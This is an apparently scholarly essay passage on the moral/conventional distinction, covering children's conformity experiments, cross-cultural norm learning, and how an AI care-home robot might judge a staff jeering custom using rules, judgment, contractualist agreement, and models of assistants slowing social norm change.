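Recognizing that something is wrong helps a child little if they give in as soon as others approve of it. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested whether 132 preschoolers, averaging just under four years old, would give in to their peers. The children judged moral and conventional violations and compared the lengths of lines, first on their own and then after watching two other children always give the wrong answer. They conformed somewhat on all three tasks, but more on conventions than on moral matters or line lengths.

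The difference did not appear in a later study in Singapore. In *When to swim with or against the tide*, Kim (2018) showed 58 four- and five-year-olds drawings of moral violations, such as hitting and name-calling, and conventional ones, such as wearing a bathing suit to daycare. Two children in a video then raised their hands to say that each act was okay. The participants switched to "okay" in about 20 percent of the moral trials and 16 percent of the conventional ones, not a significant difference. Kim suggests that Singapore's formal moral education, which emphasizes good and bad behavior, may lead children to distinguish less clearly between morality and convention. The result could also be due to chance, because each analysis could include only about 40 children.

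Some children became stricter instead, in 10 percent of the moral trials and 8 percent of the conventional ones. They may have been reacting against the pressure. But children sometimes change an answer just because an adult asks again, which could explain some of the switches in both directions.

Even in Singapore, the children did not go along with the majority in about four-fifths of the moral trials. *La confianza de los niños en el consenso depende del contexto* reports stronger resistance when a majority approved of excluding a child from a group activity. Children sided with the one person who objected, even when the excluded child was from a different ethnic group than theirs. The evidence suggests that young children often resist a majority that endorses harm, but not that they reliably resist it more than a majority that only breaks a convention.

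### Where the distinction breaks down

Kelly and colleagues object that researchers had tested the theory on too few kinds of harm. Almost all the harmful acts in earlier studies were things children do in a schoolyard, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. Kelly and colleagues wrote a wider range of scenarios and showed them to 1,635 adults online. Each participant judged one pair of scenarios. In most pairs, the scenarios differed in whether an authority had prohibited the act. The table shows the percentage who said the act was OK.

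| Harmful act | Not prohibited | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing trainee commandos in mock interrogations | 58 | 9 |
| Hitting | 52 | 14 |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44 | 5 |
| Whipping | 22 | 6 |
| Abusing prisoners | 15 | 1 |
| Pulling hair | 14 | 4 |

Authority made a large difference to these judgments for several of the acts, although social domain theory says it should make little difference. Many participants also thought it was acceptable for an officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004, so they did not treat the rule against whipping as universal.

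The categories can also fail when children treat apparent conventions like moral rules. In a study cited by Kelly and colleagues, children in traditional Arab villages in Israel judged mixed-sex bathing and calling a teacher by his first name much as other children judge hitting. Religious norms may be another category, according to Ritov and colleagues. Jewish, Muslim and Hindu participants in Israel and India, including children aged six to nine, restricted their own religion's norms to its followers more than they did moral norms or conventions.

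Defenders of the theory reply that an act that seems harmless to a researcher may not seem harmless to the person judging it. Royzman (2011) reports that people's beliefs about harm, broadly understood, best predicted whether they moralized two supposedly harmless acts, spitting at the dinner table and incest between siblings. Disgust and similar feelings predicted it less well.

In the online scenarios, the sergeant who abused trainees after the Pentagon banned it was also disobeying orders, so some participants may have objected to the disobedience. In the scenario, most people in the military also thought the training useful, so someone who accepted the abuse when it was permitted may have noticed the harm but considered it justified. This reply is consistent with the idea that people care about harm whatever the rules are, but not with the simpler claim that they judge every harmful act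 to be wrong regardless of authority. *On the Morality of Harm*, by Stich, Fessler and Kelly, responds to critics of the 2007 study.

In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the philosopher Nicholas Southwood draws the line differently, by the role a social practice plays in grounding the judgment. Passing the tin to the right is wrong only because people here pass it to the left, while the wrong of humiliating a newcomer doesn't depend on a practice in this way. Practice still affects what counts as humiliation, because a nickname can be an insult in one workplace and a sign of affection in another. The robot would have to learn these local meanings to recognize the harm.

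The lunch custom is more like the abuse of the commandos than like hair pulling, because the staff may say that it toughens people up and call anyone who stays silent disloyal. Leibo and colleagues argue that the function of moral talk is to sanction people, and that norms often favor some groups over others. If the robot treated moral language as the sign of a moral norm, it could conclude that jeering was a duty.

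It is also unclear whether language models process moral norms separately from other norms. Researchers often call part of a model "moral" because it responds differently to moral and immoral text. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers rarely compare moral norms with other kinds of norms, so a part labeled "moral" might respond just as strongly to bad manners.

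### Local standards and children's own rules

Children learn local standards even for matters that affect people's welfare. Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, studied two communities living in the same villages in the Republic of the Congo. Among the BaYaka, who forage, anyone may ask for a share of what someone has, and the owner must give it. Among the Bandongo, who mainly fish and farm, resources belong to families, and what a person owes depends on kinship, status and past exchanges. A BaYaka child might therefore condemn a refusal to share that a Bandongo child would accept.

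In the study, 24 of 31 BaYaka adults said they had learned to share within their own group mainly by watching and imitating, while 22 of 35 Bandongo adults said somebody had told them how. Lew-Levy and colleagues suggest that the Bandongo rules have more conditions, which would make them harder to learn by watching.

The researchers also had 179 children and adults choose between keeping two candies and giving one away. They expected children to reach adult levels of sharing sooner with their own group than with the other group. They found no such difference, and concluded that children acquire both norms by middle childhood. But the game provides little evidence about timing, because the estimated sharing rate hardly differed between infants (42 percent) and adults (36 to 45 percent). The interviews and years of fieldwork are better evidence that children learn their community's standards.

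The study also shows why a robot should judge a norm and its sanctions separately. Bandongo people may accuse a family of witchcraft if it has much more than others. The accusation discourages hoarding but could hurt an innocent family. In the care home, it may be good for staff to admit their mistakes, even though jeering is a bad way to make them do it.

Children also make and change rules. Five-year-olds readily invent their own, although the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget thought that young children regard rules as fixed. Children also consider where a rule came from when deciding who may change it. BOLD describes a study in which four- to seven-year-olds watched videos of three children playing a sorting game. When an adult or one of the children had made the rules, viewers thought that only that person could change them. When the three had agreed on the rules together, younger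 viewers thought that any of them could change the rules, while older viewers thought that nobody could.

This ability could help with a bad custom. If the robot finds out that the head nurse started the lunchtime jeering, it can infer that the staff would probably accept the head nurse ending it. The robot should not change the custom by itself, but it can mention that people made the rule and could change it.

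### Fixed limits and judgment

A designer could give the robot a short list of things it must never do and let it learn everything else locally. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to apply such rules, in which a supervisory program checks each action before the main system carries it out.

Whether this robot reads at lunch depends on how the list is worded. If the list forbids humiliating people, the robot refuses, however many staff want it to read, but it goes ahead if the list forbids only physical injury. A designer could be cautious and forbid the robot to mention anyone's mistakes in public, but then it could not call out that a nurse had left the medicine cupboard open.

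Anthropic compares rules with judgment in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Rules make a model predictable and easier to evaluate, but they "fail to anticipate every situation". Judgment can adapt to new situations and weigh considerations against each other. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) quote these passages in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* and think a constitution favoring judgment should in principle cope better with change.

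A robot with good judgment would consider how the lunch custom affects people. It would probably refuse to read the list to a frightened newcomer, but might join in if she had started telling funny stories about her own first week. The staff could try to persuade it to take part, for instance by saying that the newcomer would feel left out if they skipped her. The manager would find it harder to predict what such a robot would do, or to check afterwards whether it had reasoned well.

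Children may value predictability too. Ritov and colleagues report pilot data in which children compared three aliens at a traffic light. One always waited for green, one crossed on red only when the road was empty, and one never waited. Children chose the alien that always waited as their guide to an unknown planet, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the flexible one. That choice is reasonable for someone who can't yet tell good judgment from bad. For the same reason, a care home might want firm limits for clear cases of cruelty and leave the rest to judgment.

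### What the affected people could agree to

Levine and colleagues propose that an AI system should approximate the agreement that the people affected by a decision would reach under ideal conditions. It could bring them together to negotiate, simulate the negotiation, or imagine what would happen if everyone followed a certain rule. Where similar cases have been settled, it could apply a stored rule. The system should choose the method with the greatest expected benefit after subtracting the time, computation and other resources it uses. The lunch custom therefore justifies more thought than the biscuit tin, for which a stored rule is enough.

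One way to compare possible agreements is to multiply everyone's gains:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

Here Δuᵢ is how much person *i* gains compared with not cooperating. Suppose an ordinary welcome lunch gives two long-standing employees 2 points each and the newcomer 3, for a product of 12. A lunch with a quiz about the home gives them 3, 3 and 1, for a product of 9, so the robot should suggest the welcome lunch. The jeering gives the employees 1 point each and takes 10 from the newcomer, so she would not agree to it. The program has to rule out such arrangements before it multiplies. Otherwise, if two newcomers each lost 10 points, their losses would multiply to +100, and humiliating both would get a high score.

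The answer also depends on what the robot compares the custom with. If the newcomer badly needs a job, she may prefer this job with the jeering to no job at all, so the robot should compare the same job with and without the jeering. Levine and colleagues also require that nobody coerce or deceive the parties, so a newcomer who laughs along because she has seen what happens to people who refuse has not agreed.

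A harder problem is that victims later become participants. If an employee loses 10 points once but gains half a point from each of the next 30 newcomers, she comes out 5 points ahead and might have accepted the custom in advance, but someone who leaves after a year would not. Simulating an agreement therefore gives a clear answer only after someone has decided who counts as a party and over what period.

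### Values as a moving target

A developer could use any of these methods with a set of values chosen once and never revised. Hadfield argues for a general capacity to learn norms, backed by institutions that settle doubtful cases, and her argument also counts against fixing values this way.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a related case against aligning AI with people's preferences. Preferences change and depend on context, and people construct them from deeper reasons and values. The paper proposes aligning each system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system.

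This approach could handle the lunch custom well. The robot would ask what a care home's assistant is for, so the staff's wish to hear the list would not be reason enough to read it out. Staff, managers and residents would probably agree that the assistant records errors to prevent more of them, and that reading them out for fun would be a misuse. But future newcomers can't take part in the negotiation because they haven't been hired yet. If only the current staff set the standard, they might write the custom into it. A robot that could learn local norms but had no outside institution to consult would face the same problem.

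### When the learner changes the norms

A child who adopts a bad norm has little effect on her community, but an AI system that very many people use can change the norms it is learning from. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems changed people's views. In one, short conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effects lasted at least two months.

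Their mathematical model shows how personal assistants could slow the development of norms. It represents a user's values as V, the assistant's estimate of those values as M, and the values that currently work best in society as E. These change as follows:

- Rate of change of V = α(M − V) + *w*(E − V)
- Rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

The user learns E from society at rate *w*, while the assistant pulls the user toward its estimate of them with strength α. The assistant updates that estimate at rate λ, so the estimate reflects the user's past. If E moves at a steady speed, the user ends up (α + λ)/(λ*w*) time steps behind it.

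With two of the default settings, *w* = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a user whose assistant has no influence is 20 steps behind society. An influence of 0.1 doubles this to 40 steps, and an influence of 0.5 raises it to 120. The assistant stays 10 steps behind the user in every case. Because it still seems to understand them, the user may continue to trust it while both fall further behind society.

In an extended version of the model, society's norms also follow what people currently think. If they do so at a rate of 0.05, norms change at half the speed that outside events alone would produce, even when assistants have no influence. When assistants' influence is 0.1, norms change at a third of that speed, and when it is 0.5, at a seventh. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. Assistants can also shift norms instead of slowing their change. When the researchers added values set by a developer,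 those values pulled different communities toward the same point, even when the communities had little influence on one another. Fixed limits could have this effect if they covered much more than serious harm.

These results come from a simplified model, so they show what could happen but not how large the effect would be in real life. As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the assistant reduce its influence, and update its estimate faster, when the user is out of step with society. But their model assumes that society is moving in the right direction, and they acknowledge that it can't distinguish a harmful change from a good one.

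Suppose the lunchtime jeering began six months ago under a new manager, and one nurse still thinks it is wrong. An assistant anchored to her earlier values would help her keep objecting, while one that adapts to the group's current norms would support her less because she disagrees with her colleagues. If the custom were 20 years old and the staff had just begun to object, the anchored assistant would slow the reform and the adaptive one would allow it. A better assistant would adapt to different norms at different speeds. It could accept a new way of passing the biscuit tin within a day, but it would ask who gets hurt before accepting a new way of treating newcomers.
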